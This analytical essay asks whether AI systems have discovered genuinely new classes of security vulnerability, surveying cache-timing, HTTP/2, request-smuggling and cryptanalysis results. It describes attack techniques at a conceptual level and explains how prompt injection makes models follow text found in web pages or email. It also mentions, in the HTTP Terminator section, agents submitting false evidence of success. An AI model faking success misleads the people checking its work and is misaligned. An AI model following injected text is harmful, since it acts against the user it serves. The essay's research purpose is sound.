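Suppose a public library's website shows a reader's loans at an address ending in `/loans/5021`. The server checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the loans are theirs, so a reader who changes the number to 5022 sees a stranger's borrowing history. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would miss this bug because the server has returned an ordinary page to a logged-in user.

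An agent that reads the source code may notice that the pages for renewing and reserving books check that the reader owns the record, while this page doesn't. It can then create two accounts and use one to open the other's loans. A simple script can run the same test once somebody has stated the rule that readers may see only their own loans. Older tools generally needed a person to supply that rule, but a language model can often infer it from the surrounding code.

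In 2024, Unit 42's researchers used AI to look for this type of flaw, known as broken object-level authorisation, but they had to design a narrow workflow and set much of the strategy themselves. By 2026, its agents could start from a broad goal, decide where to look and revise a failed demonstration.

This is an advance in automation, but the 92% figure overstates it because fuzzing is only one kind of automated search. As Mosk notes, scanners have for many years found flaws that let attackers inject database commands and scripts. Fuzzers can also detect path traversal and command injection if somebody adds a suitable check. Access control flaws are the better example of bugs that earlier tools handled badly. Unit 42 reports that they dominate its PHP, Java and Python results, but doesn't give a total.

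People already knew about these kinds of bugs. Before the Glasswing launch, slightly more than half of the participating firms' disclosures were flaws that require an understanding of the program's purpose to find. The library's missing check would be a new instance of a well-known kind of mistake.

### Different models, different bugs

Unit 42 also ran several models on the same 14 projects and found little overlap in the vulnerabilities they discovered. The most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. The models agreed more often on small packages, which have less code to explore, than on large applications.

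Unit 42 takes this as a reason to use several models together, which seems sensible. But one model might also produce two rather different lists if run twice, because an agent makes many choices during a search. Unit 42 reports no repeat runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models' particular strengths and how much from chance.

Different bugs also aren't necessarily different types. One model might find a missing ownership check on the loans page, and another might find the same mistake on the reservations page. The result does suggest that a single scan misses a lot. If several capable models search the same code and find mostly different bugs, there are probably many more that none of them found. It also means that the mix of bug types found by one model may not hold for another.

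### What a changed mix means for new classes

Memory corruption's share of bugs could rise from 18% to 58% even if every bug involved were a familiar mistake, such as a forgotten length check. A new class of bug could also appear without visibly changing the mix. If one of NOVA's 14,090 findings were the first example of a new class, it would account for 0.007% of the total. It might not even look unusual, since whoever sorted the findings would have to put it in an existing category, as NIST did with Spectre.

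The mix is more useful for showing which kinds of bug a system could report at all. Unlike Big Sleep's published experiments and DARPA's contest, NOVA reported thousands of flaws in categories where crashes are not the usual evidence. Its results only partly rule out reliance on crashes as the reason for the absence of new classes, because NOVA's agents still checked whether outside data could reach a list of operations already known to be dangerous.

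Neither vendor claims to have found a new class of bug. Verma's argument is about which known families AI finds most often, and Unit 42 names only established types. Unit 42 also says that the best human researchers still lead in "creative synthesis" and "unusual intuition". It gives no measurements to support this, but the concession is notable because the company is promoting its own AI system. Any new kinds of bugs would most likely be among the findings that reviewers struggled to classify, and neither vendor says how many of those it had.

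## Has an AI system produced a new attack technique or class?

AI systems have produced several new attack techniques and new combinations of known weaknesses, in some cases with very little human help. No candidate published up to August 2026 is clearly a new class. The closest is Shared-Parser Confusion, an idea about web servers that an AI system proposed and Kettle (2026) presents in *Can AI do novel security research?*. Earlier work partly anticipated the idea, and it still lacks outside confirmation.

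### What a candidate has to show

Suppose someone announces that an AI system has invented a new kind of attack. Five tests help to judge the claim:

- Nobody had already described the idea in a catalogue, paper or advisory.
- The weakness recurs in systems that don't share code.
- Defences designed for known classes fail to stop the attack.
- The idea came from the AI system rather than its operators.
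- Someone independent has confirmed that the attack works and that it is new.

An attack must recur elsewhere to count as a new class, but not to count as a new technique. Either claim is stronger if existing defences fail to stop the attack, as happened with return-oriented programming.

It is rarely clear whether an idea came from the AI system or its operators, because the operators always make some of the choices, much as a supervisor might choose a student's thesis topic. It is reasonable to credit the system unless the operators also supplied the insight that makes the attack work.

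Confirming that an attack works is much easier than confirming that it is new. A vendor that patches a flaw has good reason to check that the flaw is real, but little reason to search twenty years of papers for an earlier description.

### AutoCAT's guessing game

People have designed many cache-timing attacks by hand, including those that Spectre uses to read out a secret. *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches for such attacks automatically. It uses reinforcement learning, not a language model that has read about earlier attacks. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

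The researchers set up the search as a game. An attacking program and a victim program share a cache, and the victim reads a secret address when it runs. AutoCAT controls the attacker and wins by guessing the address. Three things define the game:

- The state is a record of recent steps. It includes what AutoCAT did, whether each of its reads was fast or slow, and whether the victim has run yet. AutoCAT gets no description of how the cache works.
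- The actions are reading an address, letting the victim run, and making a guess. In some versions AutoCAT can also remove an address from the cache.
- The reward is one point for a correct guess and minus one for a wrong guess. Each step usually costs a hundredth of a point, which favours short attacks.

In a textbook attack on a cache with four positions, the attacker fills all four, lets the victim run, and then checks all four to see which entry the victim pushed out. AutoCAT learned to use only three. If none of those three had changed, the victim must have used the fourth.

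Most of the attacks AutoCAT found were of known types. One worked against a cache design that locks the victim's data in place, which had been judged secure in this setting in an earlier formal analysis. The data stayed where it was, but the victim's reads still changed the cache's record of recently used entries, and the attacker could detect the change. AutoCAT rediscovered this attack, which other researchers had already published.

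The possible new technique came from an experiment with detection. Some defences watch for an unusual number of cache misses by the victim program, which occur when it reads data that is no longer in the cache. The researchers penalised AutoCAT and ended the game whenever its attack caused the victim to miss. It found a sequence that avoided these misses by overlapping several attacks on the cache's record of recent use. Luo and colleagues call this "a novel combination of the two recent attacks". The two are the attack on that record, published in 2020, and the overlapping method, published in 2021.

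The researchers then built an attack from part of the sequence and named it StealthyStreamline. They extended it by hand to the larger caches of real processors. On four Intel processors, it sent data 22% to 71% faster than one of the 2020 attacks, with error rates below 5%. These tests used a cooperating sender and receiver within a single process, which is easier than stealing data from an unwilling victim.

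AutoCAT's designers specified the game's possible moves, what counted as winning, and the goal of avoiding cache misses by the victim. AutoCAT found the order of the moves, and people recognised that this order was new. The game could not produce a new class of attack, because every winning sequence reveals an address through cache timing and is therefore a cache-timing attack.

StealthyStreamline is a new combination. It could reasonably be called a new technique too, because it evades a defence that monitors cache misses. But the evidence that it works comes mainly from its inventors. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) credits AutoCAT as the first system to explore cache-timing attacks with reinforcement learning, but that credit is for the search method, not the attack. Detectors can also adapt. *MACTA*, a related project, trained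 attackers and detectors against each other, and its detectors caught 97.8% of instances of an attack that wasn't in their training.

### Two old tricks against HTTP/2

A more recent combination affects most major web servers. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* describes an attack that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built from two methods known for about a decade.

HTTP/2 is a protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate. To save space, it lets a browser send a piece of information once and refer to it later with a single byte, which the server expands into a full copy. It also lets the browser specify how much data it is ready to receive. An attacker can use the first feature to fill the server's memory while sending very little data, and the second to stop the server from freeing that memory. In Calif's demonstration against Apache, a single client tied up about 32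 gigabytes of memory in 18 seconds.

Servers already defended against the memory-filling half by limiting the total size of the expanded information. The new attack uses almost empty entries. Most of the memory goes to the records the server keeps about each entry, so the attack never triggers the limit.

This combination is much stronger than most chains of bugs because it recurs. Calif lists five servers with the weakness, including nginx, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, and blames the specification that all five follow. The attack also shows that defenders in general need to limit the number of entries as well as their total size. The maintainers of nginx and Apache released fixes, which is good evidence that the attack works.

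Calif concedes that "None of this is completely new", but believes nobody had combined the two methods against these servers before. The post's writer had reviewed HTTP/2's compression scheme at Google in 2012 and never considered this attack, which suggests the combination was easy for an expert to miss. It is unclear how much of the idea was Codex's. According to the post, Codex recognised that the two methods fit together, but the credits name a researcher, Quang Luong, as the exploit's discoverer, and the post doesn't record what he asked Codex to do.

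### Can a model reinvent an unpublished technique?

James Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes the web-security testing tool Burp Suite. In 2026 he built the HTTP Terminator, a system meant to invent attack techniques and prove them on live websites. He focused it on request smuggling, or HTTP desync, in which two servers disagree about where a web request ends. He had researched these attacks for four years, so he was unusually well placed to tell whether a technique was new.

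Before building the system, Kettle tested whether models could come up with a technique that he had invented but never published. The technique detects changes that a website's front-end server makes to requests before passing them to the server behind it. If a short piece of text reaches the second server's length limit sooner than it should, the front end must have made it longer.

The best OpenAI and Anthropic models available at the time never suggested the technique when he asked a general question. A narrower question that ruled out one obvious answer raised the success rate to 5%. He then added a hint, an older trick of his that had led him to the technique, and the rate fell to zero because the models focused on the wrong part of the hint. When he repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same hint raised the success rate to 30%.

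Few experiments test a model's originality this directly, since the models couldn't have read the answer in Kettle's published work. But he doesn't report the number of attempts, and the 30% depended on a hint that already contained half the idea. The result suggests that newer models can at least sometimes transfer an idea from one problem to another, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would find the right starting point alone.

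### The HTTP Terminator's new techniques

When asked directly for new techniques, the models mostly repeated published work, including Kettle's own. He warns that the best early suggestions were obscure enough to look original to a newcomer. This makes it very hard to judge a language model's ideas without deep knowledge of the field.

His solution was to give the model a tiny piece of unfamiliar reading each time. The system worked as follows:

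1. It split 138 internet specifications into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. A model used each fragment as inspiration for unusual web requests, which produced 30,000 distinct candidates.
2. It tried these on 30,000 websites whose owners permit security testing. A candidate counted as promising if an ordinary request, sent separately, suddenly received a different response.
3. Agents tried to show that each promising result had a real effect on security. Ordinary code checked their claims, because the agents sometimes submitted false evidence of success.
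4. A model tried to explain each finding and suggest further attacks based on the explanation.

Because the check in the second step doesn't specify what the changed response should look like, it can flag unfamiliar kinds of interference between requests. AutoCAT could succeed only by guessing an address.

The system found roughly 700 vulnerable targets. Its most productive idea came from a sentence about how to read certain responses from a server. The model suggested using the same content type in a request, which Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to. The model's elaborate version of the idea failed on every target, but a simpler one worked on more than 200 websites running several server programs.

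In this field, Kettle counts new triggers, new patterns, new classes, and new ways to exploit them as novel. By the broader standard used for other bugs, a new trigger for request smuggling is at most a new technique, because the underlying weakness has been public since 2005.

One of the new exploitation methods came almost entirely from an agent. Attackers can use request smuggling to make a website send them a response meant for another visitor. The attack requires the back-end server to produce an extra response, but if that response arrives too early, the front end often detects it and closes the connection. The only known remedy was to send a flood of requests and hope for good timing. Kettle had an agent propose 16 improvements and test them all. The one that worked left the hidden request slightly unfinished, so the back-end server couldn't answer it until another visitor's request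 arrived.

This is a good example of a new technique from an AI system. Kettle chose the problem, but the agent supplied the idea, and automated tests showed that it worked on live sites. The main evidence that the technique is original is Kettle's own judgement. Apache Traffic Server's developers patched a flaw that the project found, and other companies traced flaws to their products, but these responses don't confirm that the methods were new.

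### Shared-Parser Confusion

The project's most ambitious claim developed from the finding about content types. A program that relays web traffic must read both requests and responses, and its developers may reuse the same code for both. A rule intended only for responses can then take effect when it appears in a request. An attacker who sends such a request can reach features the developers never meant to expose.

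When the system analysed the content-type finding, it suggested that shared code was the cause. In some runs it also proposed that a request might exploit any feature meant for responses. Kettle recognised how widely this could apply and named it Shared-Parser Confusion. The idea would also explain some odd behaviour he had seen before, such as servers acting on an instruction to set a cookie when it arrived in a request.

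PortSwigger's executive summary, *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), calls this "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". The full paper more cautiously calls it a novel attack concept, and the tests had mixed results.

Kettle searched for earlier descriptions and found a partial one in the researcher Orange Tsai's work on Apache. Tsai had exploited a similar confusion there but hadn't generalised it to other servers. This earlier work weakens the claim of novelty but doesn't rule it out, since return-oriented programming also had several forerunners.

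The evidence of recurrence is better, because the content-type attack worked on several unrelated servers. However, the successful attacks that Kettle reports from this idea are all forms of request smuggling. To prevent them, he recommends using HTTP/2 or later between the servers, as he did before this project. A sceptic could therefore call Shared-Parser Confusion a new cause of a known class of attack.

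A good reply to the sceptic is that request smuggling requires two programs to interpret the same request differently, while Shared-Parser Confusion is a mistake inside one program. The case for a separate class will become much stronger if researchers use Shared-Parser Confusion to attack unrelated servers in ways that don't involve smuggling.

Kettle writes that the discovery was "not fully autonomous" and that neither he nor the system would have made it alone. He had told the model to look for consequences beyond the original attack, and found that it could make small connections but struggled with larger ones that he could see.

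The biggest gap is the lack of independent confirmation. Kettle's employer has used lessons from the project in a commercial product, which is a reason to want outside checks. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, praises the work but considers the method a bigger lesson than the HTTP findings, and its comments aren't a replication.

Kettle also reports a possible class called response forking, in which one request produces two responses even though the servers interpret its length the same way. The system's requests exposed the behaviour on one site, and Kettle worked out what was happening but couldn't turn it into a working attack there. Two other ideas from the system, involving the first line of a response and the way caches store partial files, also remain unproven in practice.

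### PortSwigger's yearly lists

Kettle also runs an annual list of the best new web hacking techniques, chosen by a community vote and an expert panel. The number of nominations is a rough outside check on whether AI has caused a surge in new techniques. *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025* reports 63 nominations, compared with 121 in *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024*. Of those 121, 103 remained after Kettle removed the ones that were out of scope or not innovative.

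The fall in nominations is only weak evidence against a surge by the end of 2025, because nominations depend on how much people publish and promote. Kettle suggests that researchers may have been too distracted by AI. The security newsletter tl;dr sec credits three of the 2025 entries to Vladislav Korchagin, Alex Brown and Shubham Shah, but a model could have helped them, so the list doesn't show where the ideas came from. The HTTP Terminator appeared in August 2026, too late for the 2025 edition.

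### Mathematical attacks on ciphers

AI systems have also attacked the mathematics behind encryption. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of talk slides, distinguishes two approaches. By 2019, some researchers were training neural networks on samples of encrypted data. More recently, researchers have asked language models to study the encryption algorithm itself and find a weakness in its design.

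Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two main results from Mythos Preview. One is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. Nobody had established whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently, and Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

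The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Its operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The evidence that the idea came from the model is therefore stronger than it is for the HTTP/2 attack or Shared-Parser Confusion.

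The attack is also well confirmed, because anyone can run it on the small version and check whether it recovers a key. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack worked on two public challenge keys within a few hours, and that a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. It is a new technique against one scheme, and Anthropic says it doesn't affect other lattice-based schemes.

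The other result improves an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. The best attacks on the seven-round version build a huge table of intermediate results and look up values in it. One step required trying 256 possibilities. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker doesn't have to try each one. Anthropic estimates that the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

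At first the model kept responding that no improvement was possible and tried to switch to easier ciphers. The operator told it to stay with AES and look for something worth publishing, but gave it no cryptographic ideas. The model developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

This technique also seems new, but it is much less important. The attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run the attack to measure its speed. Green calls the result a small increment on work from 2013. He thinks verification is the new bottleneck, because models produce convincing but wrong results more readily than correct ones.

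A third result could be more original. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can recover a key from 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour. The best earlier attack required about 2⁸⁶ units of work. Anthropic hadn't published the method when it announced the result, so outsiders couldn't compare it with earlier techniques.

### Where the candidates fall

AI companies' reports on software exploits add little to this list. The exploits that Carlini and colleagues described used established methods, and outsiders can't yet check the details the team withheld.

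| Candidate | Source of the idea | Main reservation | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthyStreamline | AutoCAT found the sequence and people built the attack from it | People had published both ingredients | New combination |
| HTTP/2 memory attack | Codex and a researcher, in unclear proportions | Both methods were about ten years old | New combination |
| Unfinished hidden request | An agent in the HTTP Terminator | Only Kettle has vouched for its originality | New technique |
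| Shared-Parser Confusion | The HTTP Terminator, with Kettle | Partial forerunner and no outside replication | New technique, possibly a new class |
| Response forking | Kettle, from the system's results | One site and no working attack | Unproven |
| HAWK attack | Mythos Preview | Applies to one scheme | New technique |
| Seven-round AES attack | Mythos Preview | Too costly to run | New technique |

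None of these is an established new class. An AI system may still have found one, since a company may be keeping a discovery private or someone may have published one since August 2026. Shared-Parser Confusion could also be recognized as a new class later, as Spectre was.

### A new class that people found in AI

Prompt injection is a new class of attack that emerged from the spread of language models, but people discovered it. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed publicly that a user's text could make a model ignore its developer's instructions. Simon Willison named it that month, by analogy with SQL injection. In 2023 *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and colleagues, showed that the malicious text could also come from a web page or email that the model reads for its user.

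The weakness exists because a language model receives its instructions and data as a single stream of text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. That defence doesn't carry over to language models because they have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

Prompt injection recurs in products from unrelated companies, and many independent researchers have reproduced it. It has the recurrence and outside confirmation that Shared-Parser Confusion still needs, but it fails the test of origin because it is a weakness in AI systems that their human users recognised.

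## Would these results reveal a new class if the systems could find one?

These results probably wouldn't reveal a new class even if the systems could find one, because new classes are so rare. About 2,560 public vulnerability records name an AI system as the finder, and finders just as inventive as people could easily have produced that many without finding a new class.

Rarity is only one possible reason for a record of familiar bugs. At least five explanations fit what AI systems have found so far, and they could all be partly true. They make different predictions about what else we should see:

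| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models repeat patterns from their training data | Success falls sharply on kinds of weakness missing from that data |
| Automatic checks recognise only known failures | Unfamiliar findings appear once a check accepts broader evidence of harm |
| New classes are rare for everyone | People who search the same software on the same scale find none either |
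| Reviewers and catalogues file odd findings under old headings | A careful second look at existing findings turns up some misfiled ones |
| Known types are plentiful and cheap to find | Unfamiliar findings become more common where familiar bugs run out |

### What 2,560 ordinary records can rule out

Lbath and colleagues count 2,558 AI-credited CVE records, 268 from 2025 and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026. They didn't check whether any of these records belonged to a new class, so the calculation below assumes none did.

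Let p be the chance that any one record describes a new class. If the records are independent, the chance that all 2,558 are ordinary is (1 − p)²⁵⁵⁸. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁵⁵⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 2,558, or about 1 in 850

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Under these assumptions, the record is good evidence that fewer than 1 in 850 AI finds belongs to a new class. But the bound doesn't exclude a rate of one new class per thousand bugs, and a finder with that rate would be extremely productive.

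Now suppose that people produce one new class for every 10,000 records. This rate is purely illustrative, since nobody has measured it. An AI system with the same rate would have a 77% chance of finding no new class in 2,558 records. Other assumed rates give very different answers:

| Assumed rate of new classes | Chance of none in 2,558 records |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77% |
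| 1 in 150,000 | 98% |

The bottom row may be closer to the truth. The public CVE list has 304,028 records published since 2018, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would imply about 30 new classes. If Spectre and prompt injection were the only new ones, the rate would be about 1 in 150,000.

Someone who initially thought it equally likely that AI systems never find new classes and that they find one per 10,000 records should therefore become only slightly more confident in the first view, going from 50% to 56%. If the rate were one per 10,000, it would take about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one new class. AI systems would need another ten years to reach that total at the average pace of 2026.

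This calculation overstates the evidence, because records from a few dozen organisations aren't independent trials. If one company finds 500 bugs with the same model, prompt and crash detector, that is closer to one experiment than to 500. If the 2,558 records were only as informative as 250 independent ones, the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 83.

CVE records are also awkward for counting new classes of bugs. Prompt injection became known through public demonstrations, blog posts and papers, and a class that an AI system discovered might also first appear outside the CVE list.

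### Do language models only repeat familiar patterns?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from small models that looked at one function at a time. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a classifier that received only 23 simple measurements of each function, such as the number of local variables and how deeply the loops were nested.

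The test data contained 224,533 C and C++ functions from 755 open-source projects, and 6,062 of those functions were vulnerable. The researchers scored each system by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions it detects. A perfect score is 100.

| System | F1 score |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best language model tested | 20.69 |
| Classifier using 23 measurements | 20.32 |
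| GPT-4o, without training for the task | 5.31 |
| Random guessing | 4.42 |

The difference between the top two is well within the margin of error. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the classifier's score.

Weissberg and colleagues then tested whether the language models used the same sort of information. They compared earlier and later versions of each function from the project's history and measured how much each edit changed the 23 measurements and the model's prediction. Changes in the measurements explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions, and 38% and 25% for two similar models. They explained almost nothing for the two larger specialised models. Because these larger models scored no better, Weissberg and colleagues suspect that they use other simple features, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

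A model that judges code largely by its size and shape would be unlikely to detect a new kind of mistake. But UniXcoder has only 125 million parameters, and none of the models had access to the surrounding program or could run code. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that missing context had led earlier studies to underestimate language models. In its tests on 400 pairs of functions, the best models reached F1 scores of around 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, for vulnerability types with simple, fixed patterns, such as out-of-bounds reads. Those scores aren't comparable with the ones above. If half the functions are vulnerable, labeling every function vulnerable already gives an F1 score of 0.67.

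How well a given model generalises also depends heavily on its training examples. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) trained six models on eight datasets and found that they generalised poorly to a separate benchmark, which suggests that some datasets reward memorisation. When trained on a better dataset, though, UniXcoder scored 0.767 on the separate benchmark, higher than the 0.584 it scored on test examples from the dataset it had trained on.

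The model in *LLMxCPG* (2025) did badly on classic buffer overflows, probably because its training set contained so few of them. *VULPO* (2025) reports that all the models it compared did relatively well on this type of bug, so the weakness seems to have come from the training set rather than from anything difficult about the bug.

Newer agents contradict the strongest version of the pattern-repetition argument. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested systems on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types in whole projects. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The others included specialised systems built around language models, and traditional analysers such as CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that experts have written down. On the 110 bugs in C and C++, they got these results:

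| System | Language model | Bugs found out of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 66 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 |
| CodeQL | None | 15 |
| RepoAudit | GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| KNighter | GPT-5.4 | 0 |

Codex, RepoAudit and KNighter all used the same model. RepoAudit starts from places in the code that its designers defined in advance, and KNighter turns past fixes into automatic checks, while Codex could choose what to read and search for. Much of the dependence on known patterns therefore came from the software around the model, which gives some hope that a less constrained system could find something unfamiliar.

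The agents also seem to miss bugs more because they fail to gather the facts than because they fail to understand the mistake. In one case, the Linux kernel reserved memory through its own function, `nlmsg_new`, and never released it. Both agents overlooked that function in a file of more than 17,000 lines. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of the functions that reserve and release memory, Codex's success rate on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%.

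A specialised system called LLMDFA showed its model a few examples of functions where dangerous data might enter or leave, then asked it to find the equivalents in a new project. The model still tended to give answers that resembled the examples instead of the project's own functions, which caused nearly all of the system's misses.

The study is good evidence that modern agents do more than count variables, but it can't show whether they would recognise a kind of mistake that nobody had described. All eight types of bug had long been documented, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of the individual bugs.

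### What an automatic check can recognise

An automatic check can only confirm that a program broke a rule somebody wrote. A sanitizer's rule describes a particular mistake. A rule can instead forbid the result of an attack, such as "a stranger must not learn this secret", and leave the attacker free to choose the method.

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) describes a system that uses rules of this second sort. The paper's main example is a flaw in telnetd, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. Telnetd passed the visitor's username to the login program without checking it, so an attacker could send text that the login program treated as an instruction to skip the password. The flaw involved no memory error, so a memory sanitizer would not have detected it.

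To check whether an attacker can read private files, Antiproof does the following:

1. A small trusted program generates a random secret and puts it in a file on the target system.
2. An agent attacks the target over a network, using any method it likes.
3. The trusted program accepts the attack only if the agent returns the secret.

The agent can't realistically guess the secret or pass the check with a plausible report. Antiproof has similar checks for running code, writing files, making a server send requests, bypassing a login and disabling a service. One check can cover many kinds of weakness. The check for running code can confirm attacks that use nine of the ten types of weakness most actively exploited in 2025.

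The idea could extend further. The table below applies it to classes that people have discovered:

| Class | Would a crash detector notice? | A rule about results that an attack would break |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Rarely | A visitor must not obtain a secret stored in the database |
| Format-string attacks | Often | A visitor must not run their own code |
| HTTP request smuggling | No | A visitor must not receive another visitor's response |
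| Spectre | No | A program must not learn a secret it has no permission to read |
| Prompt injection | No | The sender of an email must not obtain the reader's private data |

In principle, a check can recognise an attack of a completely unfamiliar kind. For example, someone could write the rule that Spectre breaks without knowing about speculative execution.

Antiproof was unlikely to find a new class because it restricts its search before it reaches these checks. Language models first write 32 detectors from reports of known vulnerabilities, covering 45 classes. Agents then try to exploit only the places the detectors flag. Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss a new pattern until it has a detector for it.

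The evaluation covered 50 widely used projects. The detectors flagged 17,574 places, the system demonstrated 1,212 flaws in test set-ups, and the checks accepted 510 attacks. These results show that rules about results are practical at scale, but not whether such rules uncover new classes, because the detectors would have filtered out most candidates first.

Rules based on results also have limits, because someone has to decide what needs protecting and build a realistic test environment. Antiproof, for example, doesn't cover cross-site scripting because the harm occurs in a victim's browser. A test environment that emulates a processor in software might leave out the behaviour that makes Spectre possible.

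Narrow checks convincingly explain the familiar bugs in DARPA's contest, where only bugs that caused a crash could score. They explain Unit 42's results less well, because those included thousands of flaws that don't cause crashes. Shared-Parser Confusion, the closest candidate for a new class, came from a search for any unexpected change in a website's response, which suggests that open-ended checks may help find new classes. But James Kettle also gave his system unusual starting material and years of expertise, so we can't attribute the discovery to the open-ended check alone.

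### Would anyone notice?

A system could find a new class of bug without anyone recognising it, as happened with the format-string crash of 1990. The new class could also be filed under an old label, as Spectre was in NIST's database.

Such a mistake has probably become more likely. The number of new CVE records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, according to Lbath and colleagues, so the people who classify them have far more work to do. Many findings also wait a long time for attention. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 bugs that Anthropic had reported to them directly. They may have read reports of bugs they haven't fixed, but they might not yet have looked carefully at an unusual bug among them.

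The finders may not notice a new class either. People with no previous credit received 70% of the finder credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. A newcomer using a capable model might report a strange bug as an ordinary one, though inexperience can also lead to the opposite mistake.

Rechecking a random sample of findings would be a poor way to look for new kinds of bugs that were labeled as known ones. If 1 finding in 10,000 belonged to a new class, a sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of containing one. A better method would be to have several experts classify the findings independently, without seeing the existing labels, and then study the findings they disagree about. This could still miss a new class if it resembled a known one so closely that every expert mislabeled it.

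### Familiar bugs are still cheap

An AI company that wants to report many confirmed bugs has little reason to look for unfamiliar kinds while the known ones are so cheap to find. The Antiproof scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 for each attack that passed its checks. The system also found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug again for $0.46 and the FreeBSD overflow for $1.73. Those two figures understate the cost of a first discovery, because both bugs were already public and the figures are for checking individual suspects. Even so, a search for kinds of bugs nobody has described would have to be extraordinarily productive to cost as little per bug.

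How long this lasts depends on how many bugs are left. Some practitioners expect the surge in reports to end once AI systems have searched existing code. That assumes vulnerabilities are sparse rather than plentiful, in the security writer Bruce Schneier's terms. Lbath and colleagues see no sign that bugs are running out in the code whose age they could establish.

If AI systems miss unfamiliar bugs because familiar ones are easier to find, the best place to look for new classes is software with few familiar bugs. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its developers moved to languages that prevent them. An agent searching such code might find more unusual bugs. But it might just find other known types, such as missing permission checks, so researchers would need to remove several known types before they could conclude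 much from the result.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) presents a model with specialised training in reasoning about vulnerable code, and tests it on types of weakness (CWEs) left out of that training. In Python, the model scored 0.719 on the withheld types and 0.723 on the full test set. In C, it scored 0.776 on the withheld types and 0.737 on the full set. Training without the reasoning steps lowered the score on withheld types by 37.6% in Python and 12.9% in C.

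This is evidence that a model can find types of vulnerability it wasn't specifically trained to find. But the underlying model's earlier training on general text and code almost certainly included descriptions of those types. The model was therefore like a person who has read about SQL injection but never practised finding it, which is a very different position from rain.forest.puppy's in 1998. *VULPO* also reports good results on vulnerabilities that its model hadn't seen, but these were individual bugs, so the test covered new instances rather than new types.

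A stricter test would use a model trained only on material from before a class of bug became public. For example, researchers could train a model on text and code from before 2018, give it a processor vulnerable to Spectre and the manuals, and ask it to recover a secret held by another program. Any method of recovering the secret would count. The model could be allowed to read older work on cache timing, as the human discoverers had.

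That test would need a second model of the same size, trained on later material. If the second model also failed, the task might be too hard for models of that size, and the first model's failure would be weak evidence that it lacked originality. The researchers would also have to remove any later text from the first model's training data, since a single explanation of Spectre could invalidate the result.

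Testing a model on bugs published after its training ended is much easier, but finding such bugs doesn't show that the model can find a new class. Shakevsky and colleagues assembled 20 vulnerabilities of established types that attackers had exploited and that became public in 2025 and 2026, after the training cutoff of some of their models. General coding agents found 8 to 12 of them on average in 30 minutes per project. Antiproof found 17 to 20, though its designers had studied more than 400 vulnerability reports from the projects in their tests.

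Researchers could avoid the problem of earlier reading by designing a small processor or network protocol with a weakness unlike anything in the literature, along with some ordinary bugs. Every test would then include a new class of bug, even though new classes are rare in practice. Making the weakness truly new would be difficult, because the designers might unknowingly reuse an old idea in a different form.

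Several groups could then search the invented system:

- Agents that get credit only for a crash.
- The same agents, with credit for breaking any rule about results.
- Agents with the broader rule and a copy in which someone has already fixed the ordinary bugs.
- Human experts with the same broad rule and a similar amount of time.

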